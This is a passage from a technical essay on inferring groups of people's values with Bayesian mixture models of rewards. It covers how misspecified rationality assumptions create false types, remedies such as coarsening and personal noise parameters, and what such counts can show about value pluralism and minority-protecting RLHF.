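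The two procedures also lead to different reward estimates. If people choose A 73% of the time, a model with β = 3 fits best when A is worth 1/3 more than B. Tempering halves every log-likelihood, so 1/3 still fits best but is less certain. Halving β to 1.5 instead raises the best-fitting difference to 2/3.

The choice between tempering and lowering β matters more when the researcher allows only reward differences of −1, 0 and 1. If β stays at 3, tempering leaves "indifferent" as the best single type, whereas lowering β to 1.5 correctly makes "prefers A" the best one. Tempering can remove the extra type that a wrong β creates, but it can't correct the reward of the type that remains, so a researcher who suspects that people are noisier than the model assumes should lower β instead.

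### Which types disappear first

In the example with twenty choices and a wrongly assumed β of 3, everyone mildly preferred A, and a false second type gained 0.56 nats per person. If adding a type carries a penalty of 5 nats, the false type disappears only when fewer than nine effective people are left.

For comparison with a real minority, suppose 95% of people prefer A by 1, the other 5% prefer B by 1, and the researcher correctly assumes β = 1. Twenty choices by a member of the minority favour "prefers B" over "prefers A" by 9.2 nats on average, which is strong evidence about that person. But only one person in twenty provides this evidence, and uncertainty about who belongs to which type reduces the gain. Averaged over the population, the real type gains only 0.28 nats per person, so it disappears when the effective number of people falls below 18.

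The table puts these two types beside others from earlier examples, with the same cost of 5 nats for each.

| Extra type | Real or false | Gain per person, in nats | Disappears below this many effective people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems to waste time, because nobody recorded the noise | False | 1.56 | 3 |
| Values the large goal less, because γ is wrong | False | 0.95 | 5 |
| "Prefers A", because β is wrong | False | 0.56 | 9 |
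| 5% who prefer B | Real | 0.28 | 18 |
| 2% who prefer B | Real | 0.095 | 52 |
| Inattentive tenth, ten mornings each | False | 0.058 | 86 |

With c = 50, coarsening removes the type for the inattentive tenth, but it also removes the type for the 2% who prefer B. In a sample of 200, the four people who prefer B contribute 19 nats to an ordinary posterior, which is easily enough to establish a type, but only 3.8 nats after coarsening. A c low enough to remove any of the three false types at the top would also remove both real minorities.

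Coarsening ranks types by their average gain, which doesn't reliably show whether a type is real. It shrinks every person's log-likelihood by the same factor, so four people with very distinctive preferences lose the same share of their evidence as a large group whose preferences are only slightly unusual. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that too much coarsening biases the estimated complexity downward. When the types represent what people value, this bias affects small groups most.

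The comparison above gives coarsening an advantage, because the researcher had the right β for the minority. If the researcher assumes β = 3 for the population with the 5% minority, adding the false "prefers A" type gains about 0.5 nats per person, and then adding the real "prefers B" type gains less than 0.01.

### Setting the power

The researcher can't choose ζ by ordinary inference and needs another rule. The probability of a record of choices is at most 1, so raising it to a smaller power never lowers it, and maximising the tempered likelihood would always give ζ = 0.

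If the researcher roughly knows the size of the error, c should be one divided by the expected KL divergence. In Miller and Dunson's version of this rule of thumb, c = N tolerates any error that would take at least N observations to detect. A type that repairs an error can't improve the fit by more than the whole error, so a c matched to the error limits the evidence for that type to about 1 nat, which would reliably prevent false types.

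Coarsening can leave very little real evidence. For the inattentive tenth, the closest single type differs from the truth by 0.058 nats per person, which gives a c of 17, or 17 people's worth of evidence. For the unrecorded noise, the error is 1.56 nats and c is about 0.6. For the wrongly assumed β of 3, the error is 2.2 nats and c is 0.45. A mixture can't find any types from about half a person's worth of evidence. Coarsening is designed for small errors, and several plausible mistakes about rationality are not small by this measure.

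When the size of the error is unknown, Miller and Dunson suggest plotting a calibration curve. The researcher fits the model at many values of c and plots the average log-likelihood against the average number of types above a minimum size. If the error is small, the fit at first improves quickly while the number of types stays low. After a sharp bend in the curve, more types improve the fit only slightly. The researcher picks the c at the bend, which was between about 800 and 1,000 in the test with two bumpy groups. If there is no bend, because a good fit is possible only with more types, that suggests using the model without coarsening.

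On a reward mixture, this rule would probably keep the worst false types. With 200 people, adding the time-wasting type improves the log-likelihood by 312 nats, while adding a type for the 5% who prefer B improves it by 56. A researcher reading the curve would see the false type as an essential part of the population and could easily place the minority beyond the bend.

An analyst can also report results for several values of c. Miller and Dunson did this with the velocities of 4,215 galaxies in a large cluster. With c between about 100 and 500, the mixture found the three or four large groups visible in a histogram. Without coarsening, it broke them into many small components. For demonstrators, a table of results by value of c would show which types depend on small average gains. The analyst would still need the checks on membership and changed circumstances to tell which of those types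 are real.

Some researchers use a fixed power instead of one that falls as the sample grows. According to Miller and Dunson, Grünwald and van Ommen studied a simulation in 2014 in which a fixed power made inference more robust, and proposed a method for choosing it. A fixed power only postpones false types. With ζ = 0.2, an error of 0.01 nats would produce a false type with sixteen weights after 35,500 people instead of 7,100.

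A more recent method, from *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* (Xue, Miller and colleagues, 2026), chooses the power by simulation. The paper studies the processes that cause mutations in tumours, such as smoking or faulty DNA repair. Each process leaves a signature, a characteristic set of frequencies for different kinds of mutation. The number of signatures in a group of tumours is unknown, and the standard model finds spurious ones when its assumptions fail. This resembles counting reward types, except that one tumour usually combines several signatures, whereas a reward mixture assigns each unit to a single type.

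To choose the power, Xue and colleagues start with a catalogue of known signatures and estimate how much each contributes to the real tumours. They then simulate four data sets from these estimates:

- One follows the model exactly.
- In another, 2% of each tumour's mutations come from a source unique to that tumour.
- In another, each signature varies slightly from patient to patient.
- In the last, the mutation counts have twice the variance that the model expects.

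They fit every simulated data set at a range of powers. They then select the largest power that recovers as many of the true signatures as possible, with little error, and produces no spurious ones, and apply it to the real tumours. They argue that the simulated errors don't have to match the real ones exactly, as long as they are varied and plausible, because a power protects against any error of a similar size.

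Xue and colleagues report that their method found more true signatures and fewer spurious ones than the leading alternatives, both in simulations and in whole-genome data from six types of cancer. One competitor explicitly modelled extra variance in the counts but did not handle other kinds of error. The evidence from simulations is stronger than the evidence from real tumours, because nobody knows the true processes in real tumours and the researchers had to judge those results against a catalogue.

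This procedure would be fairly easy to adapt to reward mixtures. A researcher could simulate people with a few known rewards, give some of them a different β or γ, hide a feature from the model, and look for the largest ζ that produces no false types. The simulated population should include a small group with different preferences. In the examples above, no power would both remove the false "prefers A" type and keep the 5% who prefer B, and the researcher would learn this from the simulation before using the real data.

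## When is it better to repair the model than to coarsen it?

Coarsening suits a small error of unknown origin. When a researcher knows what is wrong with the rationality model, repairing it is usually better, especially if the error is large. Leaving out the noise on the short route creates an error of 1.56 nats per person, and a posterior coarse enough to tolerate that would keep less than one person's worth of evidence. A repair can remove the false type without discarding the rest of the evidence. But every repair adds something to estimate, and choices alone often can't determine it.

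### A separate β for each person

If people differ in attention, the obvious repair is to give each person their own inverse temperature β and define the types by reward alone. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) does the first of these. Its model gives every demonstration its own β, drawn from a shared gamma distribution whose parameters are also inferred, so one demonstrator's noise provides information about the others'. Every demonstration also has its own reward, so the model has no types.

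To use the idea in a mixture, let type k have reward weights of a fixed size, and let p(β) be the distribution of β across people, the same for every type. The likelihood of a person's record under type k is then

L(k) = ∫ p(β) × ∏ₜ [exp(βQₖ(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σₐ exp(βQₖ(sₜ, a))] dβ

where sₜ and aₜ are the person's state and action at step t. This replaces the fixed-β likelihood in the Chinese restaurant rule, and the rest of the sampler can stay as it is. With an ordinary planner, Qₖ doesn't depend on β. The researcher can solve one planning problem per type and average the result over ten or so values of β, which adds little to the cost.

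Consider again the people who all prefer A by 1, half of them careless (β = 0.5) and half careful (β = 3). Write f(x; v) for the probability of choosing A x times in twenty when β times the reward difference is v. With β fixed at 1, the mixture finds two types, with differences of 0.5 and 3, and gives each record the probability

½ f(x; 0.5) + ½ f(x; 3)

When each person has their own β, a single type with a difference of 1 gives exactly the same expression, because half its members have β = 0.5 and half have β = 3. Adding a second type used to gain 1.17 nats per person but now gains nothing, so the penalty for an extra type removes the second type.

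The model needs the prior p(β) because about 38% of the careful people choose A all twenty times. For them the likelihood keeps rising as β grows, so without a prior the best estimate of β is infinite. The shape of p(β) also matters, because the mixture can again add a second type that compensates for a badly chosen shape.

The researcher must also fix the size of the rewards, and it is safer to do this by fixing something that choices depend on, such as the difference in reward between A and B. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead make the rewards of all states add up to 1, which doesn't fully separate the reward from the temperature, though they present it as doing so clearly. Suppose a person chooses between two states worth 0.9 and 0.1, with β = 1. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 also add up to 1, and with β = 4 they predict the same choices, because 4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8. The choice between the two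 explanations then depends on the prior.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf themselves call the softmax formula "rather awkward and hard to justify", and their second model doesn't use it. That model infers a person's policy from the record, then puts a prior on how much reward the policy loses compared with the best one. Some researchers may find it easier to say how much reward people's mistakes lose than to choose a distribution for β. But the permitted loss has much the same role as β and can hide a difference in reward in the same way.

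### What a personal β can hide

Giving each person their own β would merge the careless and careful halves even if they differed in how much they care about A. It can also hide whether people care at all. If half the population prefers A by 1 and the other half is indifferent, the model can place the indifferent people in the "prefers A" group with β = 0.

This affects only the overall strength of a person's preferences. If choices vary in both travel time and noise, someone who cares mainly about noise has weights in a different direction from someone who cares mainly about time, and no value of β can account for that difference.

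The table compares the gain from a second type with β fixed at 1 and with a personal β. Each demonstrator makes twenty choices. With β fixed, a type can have any reward difference, so a single type can partly fit a mixed population. The gains for the two real types are therefore smaller than when only differences of −1, 0 and 1 are allowed. With a personal β, p(β) is the distribution that lets a single type fit best.

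| Second type | Real or false | Gain with β fixed, in nats per person | Gain with a personal β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful half | False | 1.17 | none |
| Indifferent half | Real | 0.20 | none |
| Time-wasting half, because nobody recorded the noise | False | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| 5% who prefer B | Real | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The last two rows cover people whose choices go in opposite directions. Since β can't be negative, no value of it makes members of "prefers A" choose B more often than A. But a β near zero makes their choices random, which fits someone who prefers B much better than consistently choosing A does. Twenty choices by someone who prefers B favour "prefers B" over "prefers A" by 9.2 nats when β is 1 for both, but by only 2.2 nats when "prefers A" can have β = 0. With a penalty of 5 nats, the mixture then needs about 68 people instead of 20 to find the 5% minority. The false time-wasting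 type is harder to remove, because a personal β corrects for differences in attention but not for a missing feature, and ten people would still usually be enough to produce it.

### Methods that estimate expertise

More recent work learns from people of mixed ability by estimating each demonstrator's skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator a β and a personal deviation from one shared reward. The deviation represents a mistaken idea of what is worth pursuing, and β represents how precisely the person acts on that idea. The program gives more weight to demonstrators with a higher β when it updates the shared reward.

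Choices depend only on β times the sum of the shared reward and the deviation, so many combinations of the three fit equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only best solution. The likelihood even allows the shared reward to be zero, with individual deviations explaining everyone's choices, so they add a penalty on large deviations.

The method performs well at its intended task. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested it on a simulated grid with five imperfect demonstrators, using 121 combinations of noise and bias. The policies it learned did 30.3% better on average than those from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined simulated expert play of two Atari games with recordings of skilled human players. Adding the human data raised their method's average score from 768 to 910 in *Space Invaders* and from 8,049 to 9,336 in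 *Qbert*, while a standard method hardly improved.

These scores measure how well a program plays after learning from a mixed group. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the rewards only in the grid experiments. More importantly for counting types, their model assumes one correct reward and treats any departure from it as a mistake, so a minority that wanted something else would appear as a group of biased demonstrators. A reward mixture can use the personal β, but adding personal deviations would assume away much of what the count is supposed to measure.

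Independent information about skill would help more. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study cases where the researcher observes an optimal agent along with several less skilled ones, such as racing drivers ranging from amateurs to professionals. They prove that observing the less skilled agents can greatly reduce the set of rewards compatible with the behaviour. But they assume everyone is attempting the same task, so this result too applies within a type and can't establish how many types there are.

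### A separate γ for each person

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use the same discount factor for everyone, as do Beliaev and Pedarsani. A mixture could average over γ just as it averages over β, but this would take more computation. Changing γ changes Q, so using ten values of γ means solving ten planning problems for every reward the sampler evaluates.

Fitting a separate discount factor γ for each person merges the patient and impatient people who were one step from a goal worth 1 and three steps from a goal worth 2. One reward now explains both groups, even though the impatient people (γ = 0.6) chose the farther goal only 30% of the time. As with β, the danger is that it can also merge people with different rewards. A patient person (γ = 0.9) who values the farther goal at 1.00, the same as the nearer one, also chooses it 30% of the time. The mixture would put this person in the same type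 as someone who values it twice as much.

Unlike β, γ can be told apart from reward by varying the distances to the goals. If both goals were one step away, the impatient person who values the large goal at 2 would choose it 95% of the time, and the patient person who values the goals equally would choose it half the time. Giving each person their own γ is therefore a reasonable repair if each person makes choices at several distances. If everyone chooses from one starting point, the prior on γ determines which people share a type.

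When γ is wrong by the same amount for everyone, estimating a single γ for the whole group is a better first repair. This adds one parameter instead of one per person, though the data still need enough variation in delay to determine it.

### Types with room for small errors

A researcher who can't identify what is wrong with the model can let each type cover a range of behaviour. In a mixture of mixtures, each component is itself a small mixture, and only the outer components count as types. For rewards, a type might consist of several similar sets of weights, or its members' weights might follow a normal distribution around the type's centre, as in a mixed logit model. Small differences between members then don't require new types.

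Coarsening assumes that differences within a real type are smaller than differences between types. That assumption can fail when γ is wrongly set at 0.95. In the example of two distances, this error created a false difference of 0.45 in the inferred value of the large goal (1.37 versus 0.92). It also shrank the real difference between groups who valued the goal at 2 and 1.5 from 0.5 to 0.30 (1.37 versus 1.07). A type wide enough to cover the false difference would therefore also merge the two real groups.

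The likelihood also can't determine which sets of weights belong to the same type. Suppose four sets fit the data, and the model has two types with two sets each. Every way of pairing the sets predicts the same choices, so the researcher needs a prior that keeps the sets within a type close together. The number of types then depends on how close the prior keeps them.

A more general objection is that the divergence theorem of Cai and colleagues still applies to a richer component unless that component is exactly right. They don't claim this for mixtures of mixtures, whose behaviour they say has not yet been characterised. They also cite 2018 work by Miller and Harrison as evidence that letting a Dirichlet process learn each component's shape is not a simple solution.

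This objection is less serious when the sample size is fixed. When Chaumeny and colleagues allowed correlations in the mouse data, the number of groups found by the Dirichlet process mixture fell by more than half, and flexible reward types can bring a similar benefit if most of the error lies within the types. But they take more computation, because averaging over a hundred sets of weights per type means solving a hundred planning problems, whereas averaging over β usually means solving only one.

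### Merging types after the fit

A third approach is to keep the likelihood unchanged and count the clusters differently. Guha, Ho and Nguyen (2019), in *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling*, do this by merging the small surplus clusters in each posterior sample.

Merging doesn't require refitting the model, but it targets the small surplus types that come from the Dirichlet process prior. The false time-wasting type contains half the population, so no cut-off for small types would remove it. Cai and colleagues report that Guha, Ho and Nguyen also studied mixtures with a wrong likelihood, and derived how fast the estimated components and shares converge. But these estimates converge to the best-fitting mixture, which contains the false types.

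A researcher could instead merge types whose weights point in the same direction. This would combine the careless and careful halves without giving everyone a personal β. It would confuse attention with strength of preference just as a personal β does, but the original types would remain available for inspection. But a tolerance as strict as the one in Katupilla and Lakshminath's parallel program would merge hardly any types.

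### Priors that push types apart

Repulsive priors discourage similar types from the start. For each pair of types, the prior on the rewards includes a factor, such as exp(−1/d²), that approaches zero as the distance d between their weights shrinks. Petralia and colleagues proposed such priors for mixtures in general in 2012. These priors are useful when a mixture covers one group with several almost identical components.

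But false reward types are often far apart, so this prior can penalize a real difference more than a false one. The factor above lowers the log prior density by only 0.25 nats for the false time-saving and time-wasting types, whose weights are +1 and −1. The reduction is 4.9 nats for the false pair with large-goal values of 1.37 and 0.92, and 11.1 nats for the real pair, with values of 1.37 and 1.07.

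The loss also doesn't grow with the sample. The false pair at two distances gains 0.95 nats per person, so about five more people would offset the loss. The divergence result of Cai and colleagues rests on several assumptions, and they cite a theorem by Petralia and colleagues for conditions under which a prior satisfies the first. When those conditions and the other assumptions hold, repulsion delays the growth in the number of components but can't stop it. A strict minimum distance between types would stop it if the weights were bounded, because only so many types would fit into the available space, but that amounts to capping their number.

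### Checking each type's fit

Li and Huggins (2024), in *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures*, allow each component a certain amount of misfit. This differs from a coarsened posterior, which tolerates a misfit in the mixture as a whole. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a mixture with one component, another with two, and so on up to a chosen maximum.
2. In each mixture, assign every observation to a component at random, using its membership probabilities.
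3. For each component k, estimate the divergence Dₖ between its members' actual distribution and the one it predicts.
4. Choose the number of components K that minimises Σₖ nₖ × max(0, Dₖ − ρ) + λK.

Here nₖ is the number of members in component k, ρ is the tolerated misfit, and λ is a small penalty that breaks ties in favour of fewer components. Once every component's misfit is below ρ, adding another component brings no benefit. Li and Huggins prove that the procedure finds the true number of components in a large sample if each component fits to within ρ with the true number, and the whole mixture fits sufficiently badly with any smaller number.

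On 10,000 points from two skewed groups, modelled with normal components, the new criterion found two components every time. The coarsened posterior also found two when the groups were equally skewed and equally large, but it added a third when one group was much more skewed than the other, and whenever one group held 95% of the data. The new criterion took about one minute per test, compared with 140 for coarsening, which has to rerun a sampler for every candidate value of c.

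On the blood-cell samples that Miller and Dunson used, the two methods were about equally accurate. The new criterion was easier to calibrate, because the same tolerance, 1.16, worked best on all six training samples, while the best c varied widely between them. Without labelled samples, Li and Huggins plot the loss for each K against ρ and judge by eye which K is the first to stay best over a wide range, much as one finds the bend in Miller and Dunson's calibration curve.

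Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, extend the criterion to other models and drop the factor nₖ, so that a small component's misfit counts as much as a large one's. In simulations with two or three variables, the new criterion gave the wrong number of groups in 18% of data sets, against at least 40% for three standard methods that don't model the shape of the groups. The results on real cells were less clear. On the blood samples, the most accurate method was one of those three, which looks for the point where extra clusters stop reducing the spread within them. On 80 sets of mouse cells, the default version of the criterion overestimated the number of cell types by a median of two, and a version with a different divergence underestimated it by one.

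All these tests used simulated numbers or measurements of cells. Nobody seems to have tried the criterion on demonstrators' choices, which would raise two difficulties. The first is estimating Dₖ. For discrete data, Li and Huggins compare how often each outcome occurs with how often the component predicts it. That works for the number of café visits in twenty mornings, which has 21 possible values, but not for whole trajectories. Suppose 500 people choose at random among five actions for forty steps, and a type predicts exactly that. Almost certainly, no two trajectories will be the same, and the formula will give a misfit of 58 nats even though the type is exactly right. The researcher would have to compare summaries of the trajectories instead, such as how often people take each action in each state.

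A more basic difficulty is that false types may fit their members perfectly, as the time-saving and time-wasting types do. The criterion can remove them only if ρ is at least 1.56 nats, which is high enough to accept a single type that fits badly. But in the population where 5% prefer B, the criterion keeps a second type only if ρ is below 0.25 nats. As with coarsening, a tolerance high enough to remove the false types also removes the real minority.

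### Choosing a remedy

A repair is worth trying first when the researcher can name the likely fault and the data vary in a way that could reveal it. For γ, the data must include several distances per person. For a missing feature, the researcher must record the feature or observe the same people under changed conditions, since none of the statistical methods can supply information that the data lack. Coarsening and the component-wise criterion are more useful for any small error that remains after the repair. If the data can't separate two explanations, as with attention and strength of preference, the researcher should report the number of groups under each.

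| Fault | First remedy | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| β is wrong by the same factor for everyone | Let the weights take any size, or estimate one β | Weights collect at the edge of their allowed range |
| β differs between people | A personal β, with one distribution for all types | Many people have a β near zero, or some types still differ only in size |
| γ is wrong for everyone | Estimate one γ from choices at several distances | Membership still follows distance |
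| γ differs between people | A personal γ, with several distances for each person | The types change when the prior on γ changes |
| A feature is missing or wrong | Record or correct the feature | Membership still follows circumstances, or people change type when conditions change |
| A small error has no known cause | Coarsen, or allow each type a small spread | The count keeps rising with the sample, or real types in simulated data disappear |
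| The Dirichlet process prior adds tiny types | Put a prior on α, or merge small types after the fit | The extra types keep their share of the population as the sample grows |

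## What can a count of reward types show about value pluralism?

A researcher who finds three reward types among a few hundred people might report that the population holds three systems of values. That report could mean any of these claims:

- People differ in what they want.
- They fall into distinct groups, with few people in between.
- The number of groups is three.
- There are several basic values, and none of them reduces to another.

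Philosophers call the last claim value pluralism. It doesn't follow from the others, so a count of types would not establish it even if every type were real. The count can support the first three, but each needs its own evidence, and a false type can undermine any of them.

### Many types and many values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) contrasts pluralism with monism, the view that there is only one ultimate value. A monist might say that pleasure is that value, and that friendship and knowledge matter because they bring pleasure. A pluralist such as W. D. Ross says there are several basic duties with nothing in common.

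A mixture model can find several reward types when value monism is true, and only one when pluralism is true. If pleasure is the only basic value, but half the population enjoys quiet streets and the other half lively ones, the model finds two types. If fairness and kindness are separate basic values and everybody gives them the same weights, it finds one. People can also accept the same list of basic values and disagree only about the weights, which produces many types.

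The list of features doesn't settle whether value is plural either. Monists can accept a reward with separate weights on time and noise, because they accept that many different things are good. G. E. Moore accepted this and held that all good things share one property, goodness. Adding the features into one number doesn't favour monism. James Griffin argued that we can rank different goods on a single scale, their worth to a person's life, without there being a further value they all contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his view may be a sophisticated monism, and no record of choices would settle whether it is.

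One argument for pluralism is based on regret. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams point out that someone can choose rightly and still reasonably regret what they gave up. If the better option simply contained more of the same value, there would seem to be nothing to regret. Thomas Hurka replies that a monist can regret, for example, that one person got no pleasure because another got more. A reward mixture is fitted only to people's choices, while both sides of this debate are arguing about what people feel after choosing.

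Plural values can still change the number of types a mixture finds. Ruth Chang argues that more pleasure may not improve a life if it upsets the balance with other goods. People who share this view will seek pleasure when they have little and turn it down when they have plenty. A reward linear in pleasure can't represent this pattern, so the mixture may divide them into pleasure-seekers and ascetics, much as it divided people in cold and warm rooms.

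Conflict within one person can have a similar effect. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider a rule that decides which of two groups a runaway trolley will spare. A person may want the rule both to save the most people and to save their family. If a thousand strangers are in one group and the person's mother is in the other, they may have no settled answer, in which case a forced choice is arbitrary. Such choices look like those of someone with a low β or a weight near zero.

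If half the people in this conflict always save the larger group and the other half always save their family, a mixture model will separate them into two types even though they all hold the same priorities. Flanigan and Si prove that the usual softmax formula for two options corresponds to a special case in which such conflict does not affect behaviour. In their simulations, letting people report that they could not decide considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

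A count of types bears more directly on political pluralism, which concerns how far governments may restrict people who live by different values. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this view usually starts from the observation that people live by different value systems. A mixture model might support that observation, but it could not show that the systems are equally good. *Moral pluralism* (Weinstock, 1998) says that plural values might lead a society to contain radically different but equally permissible moralities. That claim does not allow us to infer plural values from differences between moralities.

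### Differences, groups and their number

A mixture shows that people want different things only if members of different types choose differently in the same situation and the researcher has ruled out differences in attention and patience. The time-saving and time-wasting types fail this test because they came from one shared reward and an unrecorded noise. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't establish even that people want different things without an assumption about how they plan.

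Showing that people fall into groups requires more evidence, because a mixture will divide people into types even when they vary smoothly. Suppose that, across people, the reward for A minus the reward for B follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero with no gaps. Most people care little either way. Everyone has β = 1, the researcher knows this, and each person chooses between A and B ten times. Every number of As from none to ten is then equally common.

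| Types | Log-likelihood per person, in nats | Gain from the last type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.475 | – |
| 2 | −2.517 | 0.959 |
| 3 | −2.409 | 0.108 |
| Smooth curve | −2.398 | – |

Under the rule that weighs gain against penalty, a researcher with a hundred people would report three types. One type, with 43% of the population, is indifferent between A and B. The other two, with 28.5% each, prefer A or B by about 2. None of these groups exists, although the result looks like two opposed camps and an undecided middle. A fourth type would gain at most 0.011 nats per person, so the researcher would report it only with at least about 580 people.

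The rationality model in this example is correct. People do differ, but the types come from a prior that allows only discrete groups. A researcher who claims that groups exist should also fit a smooth distribution of rewards, such as a mixed logit. The logistic curve has two parameters, its centre and its spread, while three types require five. With a hundred people, the smooth model scores about 8 nats better after the penalty for extra parameters.

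Real groups would be nearly as hard to confirm. If the population did consist of those three types, the smooth curve would fit at most 0.011 nats per person worse than they do. With ten choices per person, it would take more than 900 people for the three types' better fit to outweigh their three extra parameters. Recording more choices per person would help, because it would make each person's reward clearer and reveal the gaps between groups.

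A wrong rationality model can also make a population appear divided when it isn't. For example, a model that assumed a β of 3 sorted people who all mildly preferred A into two groups, "prefers A" and "indifferent".

The claim about the number of types is the most fragile, because a single false type makes it wrong even if all the others are real. The number can also be right by accident, if the mixture adds a false type and misses a real minority. For the claim to hold, both the number of types and their membership have to remain stable under refitting with larger samples, other priors and other rationality models.

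Sometimes the data give little reason to prefer one number of clusters over another. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the moral values that people and language models express in written reasons. It grouped these expressions into 73 values, with a silhouette score of 0.09. This score compares how close each item is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means that the clusters overlap heavily. Five annotators then revised the clusters and reduced them to 60. The list may be useful for comparing texts, but it doesn't show how many values there are, and its entries are not groups of people.

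### A single type does not show agreement

The opposite mistake is to find one type and conclude that people agree. Suppose half the population prefers A by 1 and the other half prefers B by 1, with β = 1. If each person chooses only once, the choices divide evenly. A single type that is indifferent between A and B predicts the same split, so the mixture would represent people with opposite preferences as indifferent, and adding more people would not reveal the second type.

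With two choices per person, slightly more people than expected choose the same option twice. Adding a second type then gains 0.023 nats per person, so it takes a hundred people or more to get much evidence for it. With twenty choices, the gain is 1.56 nats per person, and a handful of people is enough. A large preference data set can therefore provide little evidence about groups if most annotators made only one or two comparisons, or if the researcher didn't record who made which.

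A wrong rationality model can also hide disagreement. When half the people preferred A and half were indifferent, assuming a β of 0.3 hid the difference between them. A separate β for each person, too much coarsening, or a set of options that never differ on the point in dispute can also hide disagreement.

Before reporting agreement, the researcher should check which disagreements the study could have detected. One way is to simulate the same number of people making the same choices, give 5% of them a different reward, and see how often the mixture finds the minority. If it rarely does, finding a single type in the real data doesn't show whether such a minority exists. If it nearly always does, the researcher can rule out a group of that size with that reward, as long as the rationality model is roughly right. Smaller groups, and groups that differ in other ways, remain possible.

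### When each type gets a say

These errors matter most when somebody uses the types to make a decision. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce responses that score highly on a reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward model with one for each group. The method assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. It then trains the language model. At every step, it finds the worst-off group, which is the one with the lowest expected reward, and updates the language model in that group's favour, whatever the group's size.

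The case for protecting minorities is strong. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups of simulated annotators. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. They also prove a lower bound on the loss to a group when a single reward is used. This bound rises as the group's share of the population falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

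But they set the number of groups in advance, and in their larger experiments GPT-4 played annotators with two known sets of preferences. Because the groups in those experiments were real by construction, the results don't show what happens when a group is false.

Suppose a city is choosing between three routes for a new bus, all on quiet streets. Everyone values a saved minute at +1 and dislikes noise. The city inferred people's preferences from past journeys without recording noise, and one commuter in ten lived where the short way was noisy. The mixture model assigns 90% of people to a time-saving type and 10% to a false time-wasting type.

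| Route | Minutes saved | Time-saving type | Time-wasting type | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1.6 | −2 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging selects the fast route, which everyone in fact prefers, while a rule that protects the worst-off type selects the slow route, which is everyone's last choice. That rule would still select the slow route if only 1% of the population were assigned to the false type.

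If the tenth really enjoyed long journeys, averaging would still pick the fast route until they made up half the population. A rule that protects the worst-off type would pick the slow route, which would add two minutes to everyone else's journey. If the mixture had missed them and found only one type, both rules would pick the fast route, because a rule designed to protect minorities can protect only those that the mixture finds.

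The example also depends on treating the slow route as worth zero to both types. Choices show only the differences in value between options, so adding 5 to every value for the time-wasting type, making them 3, 4 and 5, leaves its predicted choices unchanged. The time-saving type is then worse off on every route, so the rule now picks the fast one. Identifying the worst-off type therefore requires a way to compare the two types' rewards, which can't be inferred from their choices.

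Averaging rewards also requires comparing reward differences between people, though adding a constant to every option's reward doesn't change the ranking. When careful and careless people all preferred A by 1, the mixture estimated a difference of 3 for the careful people and 0.5 for the careless ones. Averaging these rewards would count a careful person's preference six times as heavily as a careless person's, although they care equally about A. If the two groups disagreed about another option, the average could easily favor the careful group's choice.

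### Four kinds of user, or one medical scenario?

Published claims about value groups seldom come from Dirichlet process mixtures, but they depend on similar assumptions. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose eleven times between two AI systems. Each system displayed four of eleven ethical principles, such as privacy or fairness. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a mixture with a fixed number of groups, and chose four groups because that number gave the best fit after a penalty for extra parameters.

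| Group | Share | Largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Responsibility 0.10 |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Justice and fairness 0.59, transparency 0.42 |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Privacy 1.57, trust 0.53 |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Non-maleficence 2.08, responsibility 0.71 |

These weights are relative to solidarity, which the model fixes at zero. The largest group's weight of 0.10 on responsibility means that its members would choose responsibility over solidarity 52.5% of the time, and most of their other weights are smaller. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this group trusts institutions to oversee AI. People clicking almost at random would produce nearly the same weights, and so would people torn between principles they care about. The survey's only attention check came before the choices began, so we can't tell from it how many of the 47% were disengaged.

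A test for differences in noise between countries showed only that tastes, noise or both differed. Chinese participants had lower weights on the six principles that people valued most overall. Multiplying the overall weights by 0.55 brings all six within about 1.5 standard errors of the Chinese estimates. Noisier answers could therefore explain much of what looks like a weaker concern for privacy and safety, but so could a difference in values.

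The study handled context better than most because it randomly assigned each person to a medical, financial or educational scenario. An estimated 17% of people in the medical scenario belonged to the safety-conscious group, compared with 4% in the financial one. Because assignment was random, the scenario itself must account for much of the difference, and many "safety-conscious users" were probably responding to the medical setting. Each person saw only one scenario, so we don't know how many would have kept the same priorities in another.

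Missing features are less of a worry here than in records of everyday behaviour, since the computer chose at random which principles to display. People may still have understood a short description of fairness or dignity in different ways.

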